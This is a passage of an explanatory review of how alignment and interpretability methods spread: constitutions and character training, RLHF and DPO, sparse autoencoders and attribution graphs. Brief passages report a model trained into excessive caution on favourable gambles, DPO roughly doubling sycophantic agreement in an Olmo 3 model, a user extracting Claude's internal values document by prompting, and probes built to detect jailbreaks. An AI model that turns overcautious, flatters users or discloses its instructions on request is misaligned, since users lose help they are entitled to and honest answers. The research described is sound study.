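All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt. After training without it in the prompt, the two Gemma models behaved almost as cautiously as their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The order changed when the researchers altered the format of the decisions. The best Qwen versions then made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, far more often than models trained directly on the original format. On Gemma, the directly trained models did as well or better. The larger Gemma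 model also became too cautious when a gamble was only slightly favourable.

Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than instructions for particular situations. All the models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, an unintended side effect.

The name "character training" now covers several procedures. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on documents about its constitution, then on answers written with the constitution in view, and finally with an AI judge that rewarded answers for following it. The aim was to test whether later training that rewards misbehaviour would undo the character. The blog post *Teaching AI to Embody Characters* reports a successful replication with 47 training runs and five personas, but it puts the self-reflection stage first and DPO last, the reverse of the order in the paper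 it replicates. As with Constitutional AI, a successful rebuild may provide little evidence about the exact method it is named after.

### What developers use

Anthropic is the clearest case of adoption by a developer. *Claude's new constitution* describes the company's current training as an outgrowth of the Constitutional AI techniques it has used since 2023. The constitution Anthropic released in January 2026 replaces a list of separate principles with a long explanation of how Claude should behave and why, but keeps fixed rules for a few dangerous cases, such as helping with a biological weapon.

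The new constitution also has a larger role in training. Claude uses it to write documents that teach later models about it, conversations where it might be relevant, and answers that follow it. Claude also ranks possible answers, much like the judge in the 2022 method.

Part of this had already become public by accident. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long.

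Anyone may use the constitution for any purpose without asking, but Anthropic did not publish the code that turns it into training data. In its announcement, Anthropic gave no measurement of how much the constitution changes Claude's behaviour and warned that the model may not always live up to it. The text has still been useful to outsiders. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) drew closely on it for its own constitution, which was used to assess the values in pretraining text.

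OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and Maiya and colleagues report that OpenAI trains models to follow it. According to Lambert, Anthropic's original principles were inputs to training, whereas the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants from the finished model, so outsiders can compare a model with it. The difference has narrowed since Anthropic began writing longer explanations. OpenAI has also published deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about a written specification before answering. This shows that a second developer uses written principles to shape its models, but not that OpenAI copied Constitutional AI.

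OpenAI has also tested a related method from outside the company. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary OpenAI experiments that add stories about well-behaved AIs to a model's training, following work by Tice and colleagues. OpenAI used a model similar to o4-mini to see whether the effect held at a larger scale. The experiments are not evidence that OpenAI uses the method in a product. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories are becoming more interested in character training but gives no details of what they have adopted.

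### Results, simplicity or a famous product

The original results gave people a reason to take Constitutional AI seriously, but they don't seem to be the main reason outsiders rebuilt it. Hugging Face said the method appealed to it because users only need to write principles and can avoid paying for human feedback. NVIDIA published its instructions without any evidence that the resulting model was safer. Both projects also changed important parts of the method, which suggests they weren't mainly trying to reproduce Anthropic's findings.

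Simplicity is a better explanation. The central idea fits in a sentence, the prompts are in plain English, and a user can change the model's values by editing a list. Hugging Face edited two of the principles and got a model that refused harmful requests sarcastically. But the team also needed a capable open model, Mistral 7B, and a convenient training method, DPO. Both appeared only in 2023, so the missing code was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the largest.

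Claude's popularity probably mattered more for character training. The paper by Maiya and colleagues and Lambert's account of it both justify the work by how widely companies use the technique. The researchers were trying to understand something that already affected millions of people, even though there was little public evidence that it worked and Anthropic had given outsiders less material to copy than it had for Constitutional AI.

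Anthropic didn't need a public code release, since it had its own code and could judge the method from private results. Public code appears to have mattered more for outside research. Anthropic described character training in 2024, but the follow-up studies came after Maiya and colleagues released their code in November 2025. The leaked document and the new constitution drew attention to the subject over the same few months, so the code release doesn't fully explain the later studies. Some researchers rewrote the pipeline anyway, including a blogger who, as mo describes in *Open Character Training*, compared models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. But the test on emails relied on the released models and classifier, and it had to leave out the malicious persona because the researchers could not get access to it.

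## RLHF and DPO: two ways of training on preferences, released differently

Constitutional AI is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between answers. OpenAI built its first assistants with RLHF and did not release the training code. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same goal but far fewer parts, and its paper includes the central piece of code.

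### RLHF in three steps

RLHF began as safety research. Nobody can write an exact formula for good behaviour, and a program that maximises a poor one may do something its designers never wanted. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare short clips of a program playing video games or moving a simulated robot. A network learned to predict which clip people would prefer, as *B-Pref* (2021) describes the method, and its predictions served as the program's reward. Christiano's team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took people about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

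For language models, the method usually has three steps.

1. Developers fine-tune the model on good answers, often written by people. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores.
3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its step 1 version, where the reward model's scores become unreliable.

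The reward model predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%.

The usual algorithm for step 3 was proximal policy optimization (PPO). While the model writes an answer, a separate value network predicts the final score from the text so far. PPO makes a token more likely if the answer turns out better than predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. It also limits each round of updates, typically by giving no credit for moving a token's probability more than 20% from its value at the start of the round. PPO may need four networks in memory: the model, its original version, the reward model and the value network. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also describes PPO as sensitive to its settings.

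### What OpenAI released

In 2019, OpenAI published code with a paper by Ziegler and colleagues that applied RLHF to GPT-2, a small model by later standards. The PPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's toolkit for fine-tuning language models, largely follows that work, according to the *TRL documentation*.

OpenAI's best-known RLHF paper came three years later, without training code. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

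RLHF was clearly shown to work, and companies adopted it. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) say that ChatGPT and Claude were produced using RLHF with PPO.

Everyone else had to rebuild the method or wait for someone else to do it. By the spring of 2023, three public toolkits offered PPO for language models: TRL, trlX from the research group CarperAI, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. But Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that many groups were still struggling to get RLHF working that May, and that most "aligned" open models had been through only supervised fine-tuning.

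### The details missing from the papers

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows why the toolkits were not enough. Huang and colleagues chose to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts because summaries are short and easier to judge than InstructGPT's answers. OpenAI had released a trained model and some code for it, but they still needed 25 numbered notes to explain how to make the training work.

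Some of the notes concern choices that look trivial. For example, programs often use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores the filler, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. Code for model editing had a similar omission.

Other notes are guesses. OpenAI reported a million training episodes, but the dataset had only 116,722 prompts, so Huang and colleagues made an "educated guess" that the program had shuffled and reused them. They also suspected that summaries without an end marker got a fixed score of −1, as in OpenAI's earlier work.

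The paper and the code even seemed to differ on the random numbers used to initialize the reward model's last layer. For activations of length d, the paper gives 1/(d + 1) and the code uses 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call this a typo, but the two are consistent if the paper's figure is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Someone who read the paper's figure as a standard deviation would start with numbers about 45 times too small when d is 2,048.

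The rebuild worked. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-weight model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Two runs with a 1-billion-weight model failed despite earning high rewards. The judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words. Without working code as a guide, a newcomer could easily blame the method for such a result. This open reproduction came more than three years after OpenAI's original.

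### How DPO works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It started from the goal of step 3, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the drift from the original model, where a larger β penalises drift more strongly.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the original probability of each answer y, multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward, and divides by a number Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

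r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π₀(y) is the original model's probability, and log is the natural logarithm. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, which cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

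L = −log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

The preferred answer is w and the rejected one is l. Suppose β is 0.5 and the original model gives w a probability of 0.02 and l a probability of 0.04. Before training, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Training then raises the probability of w to 0.04 and lowers that of l to 0.02. The first term is 0.5 × log 2 = 0.347 and the second is −0.347, a difference of 0.693. σ(0.693) is two thirds, so the loss falls to 0.405. If training had instead halved the probability of w and doubled that of l, the loss would have risen to 1.099.

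DPO uses the model's own probabilities in place of a reward model, so it doesn't have to train a separate one. It also needs no value network, and because it learns from a fixed set of answers, the model doesn't have to write new ones during training. Rafailov and colleagues give the loss as a seven-statement Python function in their appendix.

DPO's built-in reward may predict people's choices slightly less accurately than a separate reward model does. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons in the same order, and DPO was less accurate at all three model sizes they tried.

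### From seven lines to a working recipe

The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and the full official training code was on GitHub within weeks. Hugging Face added a DPO trainer to TRL in version 0.5.0, released in early August, according to the release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*.

DPO's loss is simple, but a trainer also has to load data, split the work between processors and save memory, and each of these tasks can introduce errors. A later set of notes from Hugging Face, *IterativeTrainer, NEFTune and major bugfixes for DPOTrainer and Distributed Training*, lists fixes to such parts.

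Users also lacked good settings. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes the delay in DPO's uptake to the search for suitable data and for "surprisingly low learning rates", which change the weights in much smaller steps than people expected to need. That search lasted until about autumn 2023, when Hugging Face's Zephyr-β and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 showed that DPO could produce strong open models. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* reports that the institute trained the 70-billion-weight version of Tülu 2 with settings copied from Zephyr, a model a tenth of the size.

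The team behind Starling, another open model from that autumn, called DPO simpler to implement but chose a different method, according to Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*.

### Use by developers, 2024 to 2026

Many developers of open-weight models describe their training in technical reports, so the adoption of RLHF and DPO is easier to follow than that of most safety techniques. Five reports show how the two methods spread: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) from Meta; *Tulu 3* (2024), *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) from the Allen Institute; and *Ministral 3* (2026) from the French company Mistral.

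| Model | Report | Training on preferences | Other reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO, in several rounds | Tried PPO, preferred DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO | PPO on tasks with checkable answers |
| OLMo 2 | January 2025 | DPO | PPO on checkable tasks, then GRPO for the largest model |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | DPO | Further training on checkable tasks |
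| Ministral 3 | January 2026 | Online DPO | GRPO for the reasoning models |

Meta reported that DPO took less computing than PPO on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. The Tülu 3 team got slightly lower scores from PPO than from DPO, though it had not tuned PPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

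GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a simpler variant of PPO. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need a value network. If two of four answers to a maths problem are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.5 and training favours the two correct answers. A program can check such answers, so they don't require a learned reward model either.

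Developers still use DPO after this shift, but differently. The Olmo 3 team uses it mainly to improve ability, and pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one to give the model a clear difference to learn from. In Mistral's online DPO, the model writes two new answers during training and a reward model ranks them. Mistral found this significantly better than DPO on a fixed dataset, but it brings back the reward model and the generation of answers during training, both of which the original method had removed.

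OpenAI now offers DPO to customers who fine-tune its models, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used that service on GPT-4.1 mini. Offering the service doesn't show how OpenAI trains its own releases. The Allen Institute wrote three of the five reports in the table, so the table draws heavily on one organisation.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. TRL has changed along with the field, and Hugging Face now promises to keep DPO and GRPO stable, among other methods, but not PPO. It chooses which methods to promote to stable by weighing how much people use each one against the work of maintaining it. The same announcement shows that popularity measures can disagree widely. LLaMA-Factory, another training toolkit, had 69,000 GitHub stars to TRL's 17,800, but fewer than 1% of TRL's monthly downloads.

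### Whether PPO works better

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO with models of up to 6 billion weights. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written version 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. For dialogue, they tried a public model trained with PPO through trlX but could not get it to beat the base Pythia 2.8B model, which had no fine-tuning. They used a different method as a stand-in for PPO in that test. Some of DPO's early advantage may therefore have come from comparisons with imperfect reimplementations of PPO.

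Xu and colleagues tested this suspicion in April 2024. They started from the DeepSpeed-Chat code and measured how often a 34-billion-parameter model solved a programming problem within five attempts.

| | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO with small batches | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With rewards rescaled against predictions | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 7.5% |
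| With a gradually updated reference model as well | 44.4% | 9.1% |

After all three changes, PPO beat DPO on every dataset in the study, though someone who read only as far as the second row would have concluded that PPO does harm. In a direct comparison of dialogue answers, GPT-4 rated PPO's better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30%, with the rest tied.

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" also identifies a flaw in DPO's loss. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the training data show only that A is better than B. The loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, however the model divides the rest between A and C. It could give 90% to C, an answer nobody has judged. PPO's penalty for departing from the original model would prevent this if that model never gave answer C. On the hardest programming test, the DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none of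 the problems. That result is weaker evidence about training on human preferences, though, because PPO got its rewards from running the programs.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more evenly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, training the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, but only by an average of 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. The choice of data mattered much more. With DPO alone, the average score was 61.0 for the best dataset and 51.5 for the worst.

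PPO's average lead on safety was 2.3 points, but nearly all of it came from one dataset of chatbot conversations, on which DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other.

The most useful reply to PPO's supporters is that their comparisons with DPO varied both the algorithm and the age of the answers it learned from. PPO learns from answers the model has just written, while ordinary DPO learns from old ones. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two by giving DPO fresh answers at different intervals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems and, in separate runs, on ordinary requests.

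| Further training | Maths problems solved | Wins on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO on fixed answers | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh answers account for most of the gap, and DPO with fresh answers does about as well as GRPO. Results are only slightly worse when the model that writes the answers is updated just once every 10 steps, which lets the writing run in parallel with the training. The result supports DPO's loss function but weakens the case for the simple recipe that made DPO popular in 2023.

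These studies mostly measure helpfulness and ability, and a method can do well on both while making a model less safe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after the DPO stage. The increase was smaller when the researchers used only pairs that GPT had judged, so the data were at least partly responsible.

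### Better, simpler or easier to install

TRL, trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat all offered PPO before the DPO paper appeared, yet most open models were trained without it. Since PPO had better library support at first, such support cannot be the main reason DPO overtook it outside the major labs.

Simplicity is a third explanation, separate from packaging and demonstrated effectiveness. Another team can improve the packaging of a particular piece of software, but simplicity is a property of the method itself, so it helps people who write their own code as well as those who install someone else's. A programmer can check DPO's seven statements against an equation in a few minutes, whereas a mistake in a PPO program may be in any of 25 details. DPO's simplicity also made each run cheaper, which mattered even to Meta, which could afford to build whatever it liked.

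Good packaging still helped DPO spread. The TRL trainer saved small teams from writing the code around the loss, and everyone who updated got its bug fixes. But the trainer was available for months before DPO became widely used. That changed in the autumn of 2023, when Zephyr and Tülu 2 supplied settings that worked, with strong models as evidence.

Later evidence in PPO's favor persuaded few users to return to it, perhaps because a gain of 0.7 points did not seem worth many times the computing. GRPO brought many developers back to reinforcement learning, even though it requires the model to write answers throughout training. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute its popularity to its success in training reasoning models, where the improvement was large enough to justify the extra work.

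## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs: the paper first, the code later

RLHF and DPO are different methods, so comparing them can't show how much code matters to the spread of a single method. Two interpretability tools come closer to such a test. Sparse autoencoders pick out the concepts active inside a model, and attribution graphs trace how those concepts lead to an answer. Anthropic published an influential paper on each without complete code, and public code followed.

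### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can see a model's activations, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

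A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, which it picks from a large set, and then rebuilds the original numbers from them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give this version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

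Here x is the list of activations, and each row of M is a feature, stored as a direction of length one. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of learned offsets that helps keep weak features at zero. The list c records how active each feature is, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training makes this total as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features, and α sets its weight.

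Suppose the activations are (3, 4), and the available features are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Three units of A plus four of B rebuild the activations exactly, and so do five units of C. If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for A and B together but only 0.5 for C, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also trains the autoencoder to use slightly too little of a feature, since 4.95 units of C give a total loss of 0.4975, compared with 0.5 for the exact five.

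The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers name each feature after reading the texts that activate it. Cunningham and colleagues found one that responds to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next.

### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

Cunningham's team published its paper in September 2023 with a link to code for repeating the experiments. The team studied two small open models, Pythia 70M and 410M. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples and then use that description to predict where else the feature would be active. SAE features scored better than neurons or directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

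Anthropic's paper came out on 4 October. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations. They published a website for browsing the features and an appendix of training advice, but no training code.

Outsiders didn't have to wait for code. Neel Nanda, one of several researchers Anthropic had invited to comment on the work, had already replicated the main results on another one-layer model. His summary appeared with the paper. In *Open Source Replication and Commentary*, he released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and what he called "scrappy" training code.

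The rebuild was close but not exact. About 60% of Nanda's features were hardly ever active, compared with about 11% in Anthropic's main run. He wasn't sure why, but he had used a simpler way of resetting unused features. He also noticed that almost all of these rare features detected the same direction. Anthropic's researchers discussed this finding in their notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their site for interpretability work.

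SAEs therefore never really had a period when the method was public but the code was not. One team's code was public weeks before Anthropic's paper, and a replication of Anthropic's version came out alongside that paper. Both teams were following an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others, according to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of Cunningham's team.

### From rough code to a library

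Using the early code still took skill, some of which people learned through conversation. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, credits advice from Anthropic and others with making training faster. The advice included raising the learning rate gradually at the start.

SAELens, a library from 2024, made much of this routine. Users can install it with one command, then train an autoencoder or load one that is already trained. The example in Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation loads an autoencoder from Google's Gemma Scope collection in a few lines of code.

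SAE research grew quickly over the same period. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) credits both 2023 papers with starting it and lists more than a dozen follow-up papers from 2024. Most of these papers improve SAEs, measure them or look for their flaws, and few use SAEs to solve a problem that matters outside interpretability.

The usual measures of progress were also doubtful. *SAEBench* tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures and found that gains on indirect measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks.

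### Losing to simple probes

The standard alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. To detect harmful requests, for example, researchers collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations for each prompt, and fit one weight per activation value. Probes need labelled examples of what they detect, but they take almost no compute to train.

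Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE-based classifiers with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a set of practice examples, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with the SAE-based classifiers included. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE-based classifier on 14 tasks, and including SAEs slightly lowered average performance on new examples. SAEs didn't help on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled either.

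*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines and kept finding promising results, which disappeared each time they built a better baseline.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on one task with an obvious use, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

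The linear probe generalized better instead, with an AUC above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on new jailbreaks, usually by a small margin. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

SAEs did help Smith's team find a flaw in the dataset. The harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks instead of harmfulness. The team corrected this before running the comparison, which helped the probe too and made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods could find similar flaws.

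These results led the DeepMind team to deprioritize SAE research. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but did not call them useless. Nanda, who had written the first replication, co-wrote both negative studies, so the criticism came partly from people who had helped SAEs spread.

The best defence of SAEs is that they do a different job from probes, which can only find what somebody already knows to look for. In a later joint post, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare SAEs to the careful observation that comes before a theory in biology. In their view, SAEs suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test with probes and experiments. Smith and colleagues also thought SAEs were promising for investigating mysterious failures. The argument is reasonable, but whether SAEs suggest useful hypotheses is harder to test than a classifier's accuracy, so a weak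 tool is harder to rule out.

The public releases made these tests practical. Both teams used Gemma Scope, and Kantamneni's team also used a similar collection for Llama 3.1. As with model editing, sharing the tool led more researchers to use it and later helped them find its weaknesses.

Work on SAEs continued after the negative results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites studies that use them to filter training data, strengthen refusals and examine search queries. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, now lists Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's collection of ready-made tools for its newer Gemma 3 models. DeepMind responded to the evidence, but it also continued to supply tools that keep SAEs easy to use.

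### How an attribution graph works

A list of active features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a way to trace the steps. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the SAE paper with public code, was by then one of the Anthropic researchers on the project.

The method replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so it approximates a step of the computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

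The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, because it used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each point. They also hold the model's attention fixed. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output, and the influence of one feature on a later one becomes a simple product:

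A = a × w

Here, a is the earlier feature's activity, and w is the total strength of its direct connections to the later feature. In an invented example, a model is about to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", so it contributes 2. A "capital city" feature with activity 3 and a connection of 1 to the same feature contributes 3. The later feature's input is the sum of all such contributions.

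An attribution graph shows features as points and contributions as arrows, leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program typically removes about 90% of the points while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but this can still leave hundreds of points for a person to label.

Because Ameisen's team corrected the copy to match the original model's output, the match does not prove that the two work in the same way. The team therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some deviations.

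### What was missing until May

Anthropic published the code for its interactive graph viewer, pseudocode for pruning graphs and detailed advice on training transcoders, but not the program that computes the graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report that no public implementation existed when they built *circuit-tracer*.

Training was an obstacle only for people who wanted the cross-layer version. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-weight model. The smaller job would cost about $630 at a rental price of $3 an hour, although a newcomer would also pay for failed attempts. But they said the simpler transcoders already included in Gemma Scope, one for each layer, would work too, so for the smaller model outsiders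 mainly lacked the code.

The code arrived on 29 May 2025, nine weeks after the paper. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that worked with small Gemma and Llama models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had written it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mentored by two of the original researchers. A user loads a model with its transcoders, supplies a single prompt and gets an attribution graph, whereas earlier public software for a related method needed a dataset of prompts.

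Neuronpedia let people make attribution graphs in a web browser without writing code. By August, the site also let them change features and see how the model's answer changed (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

| | Sparse autoencoders | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paper | 4 October 2023 | 27 March 2025 |
| Released with it | Feature browser, training advice | Graph viewer code, pruning pseudocode, training advice |
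| First public code for the method | September 2023, from another team | 29 May 2025, from Anthropic's fellows |
| Trained parts for Gemma 2 | August 2024 | Already available from Gemma Scope |

Hanna and colleagues used the library to reproduce one of Anthropic's best-known results on the small Gemma model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. When they reversed the "Texas" features and multiplied the California features by 10, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Because the boost was so large, the experiment is better evidence that these features can control the answer than of how much they normally affect it.

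### Outside studies before and after the code

Nobody seems to have published a count of outside studies before and after the release. Searches for circuit-tracer and related work give a rough tally of papers from outside Anthropic that build, adapt or label attribution graphs: none from the nine weeks before the release and five from between November 2025 and June 2026.

- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically to save labelling work, and calls circuit-tracer the reference implementation.
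- *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through ordinary neurons.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that handles images and text.
- *CLT-Forge* (2026) is another library for training cross-layer transcoders and making graphs.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators.

The jump from zero to five is weak evidence that the code had an effect. Few teams could plan, run and write up a study within nine weeks of reading a paper, with or without a library. The later period is also much longer, and a search for the library's name is more likely to find papers written after the library existed. At least two of the five studies also did more than run the new software. The image-and-text study trained its own transcoders, and *DifFRACT* had to work out the equations for a different kind of model.

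Casual use grew faster. Lindsey and colleagues report that people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by early August, roughly 100 a day since the release. Many probably came from people trying out the site, but few of them would have tried the method if they had needed to write code.

Teams with enough engineers were willing to rebuild the method from the paper, much as Hugging Face rebuilt Constitutional AI. EleutherAI released its own library, Attribute, around the same time as circuit-tracer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a version internally and used it to study how GPT-2 compares numbers.

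Hanna and colleagues note that several libraries could train SAEs and many studies used them, while only one library could find circuits made of features and studies of such circuits were scarce. They attribute this scarcity to the technical difficulty of finding circuits. That supports the packaging explanation, but they had just written a library themselves and so had a reason to favor it. Circuits are also harder to interpret once found, and software had not removed that work.

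Several other things changed in the spring and summer of 2025. Anthropic published its method with striking examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about the urgency of interpretability. The web interface opened on the same day as the library, so their effects can't be separated. The negative results on SAEs may also have pushed some researchers towards studying circuits. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) promoted the new tool to Neuronpedia's readers within weeks.

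### Reproduced, but with known gaps

By August 2025, attribution graphs had more independent support than many of the techniques discussed so far. Lindsey and colleagues say the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings, although on small models with less interesting behaviour.

They also describe serious limits to attribution graphs. A graph explains one prompt at a time, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. It doesn't explain why attention moves information where it does. In some graphs, so much of the influence comes from the transcoder's errors that researchers can't follow the important steps.

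A transcoder can also misrepresent how a model stores information. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a kind of spiral and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers.

The neuron study from January 2026 found that circuits of ordinary neurons could be about as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE features, and it got results similar to Anthropic's on one of the original case studies. Ameisen and colleagues had said that neurons could give useful results, but thought the clearer circuits from transcoders justified the cost of training them. If the new result holds for larger models, researchers could make attribution graphs without training transcoders, which is the most expensive part.

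### What companies use them for

Several developers have studied their own models with these tools, which is research uptake even though it happened inside companies. Lindsey and colleagues mention SAE work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. According to an update on Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer now supports a type of transcoder trained by researchers at Meta.

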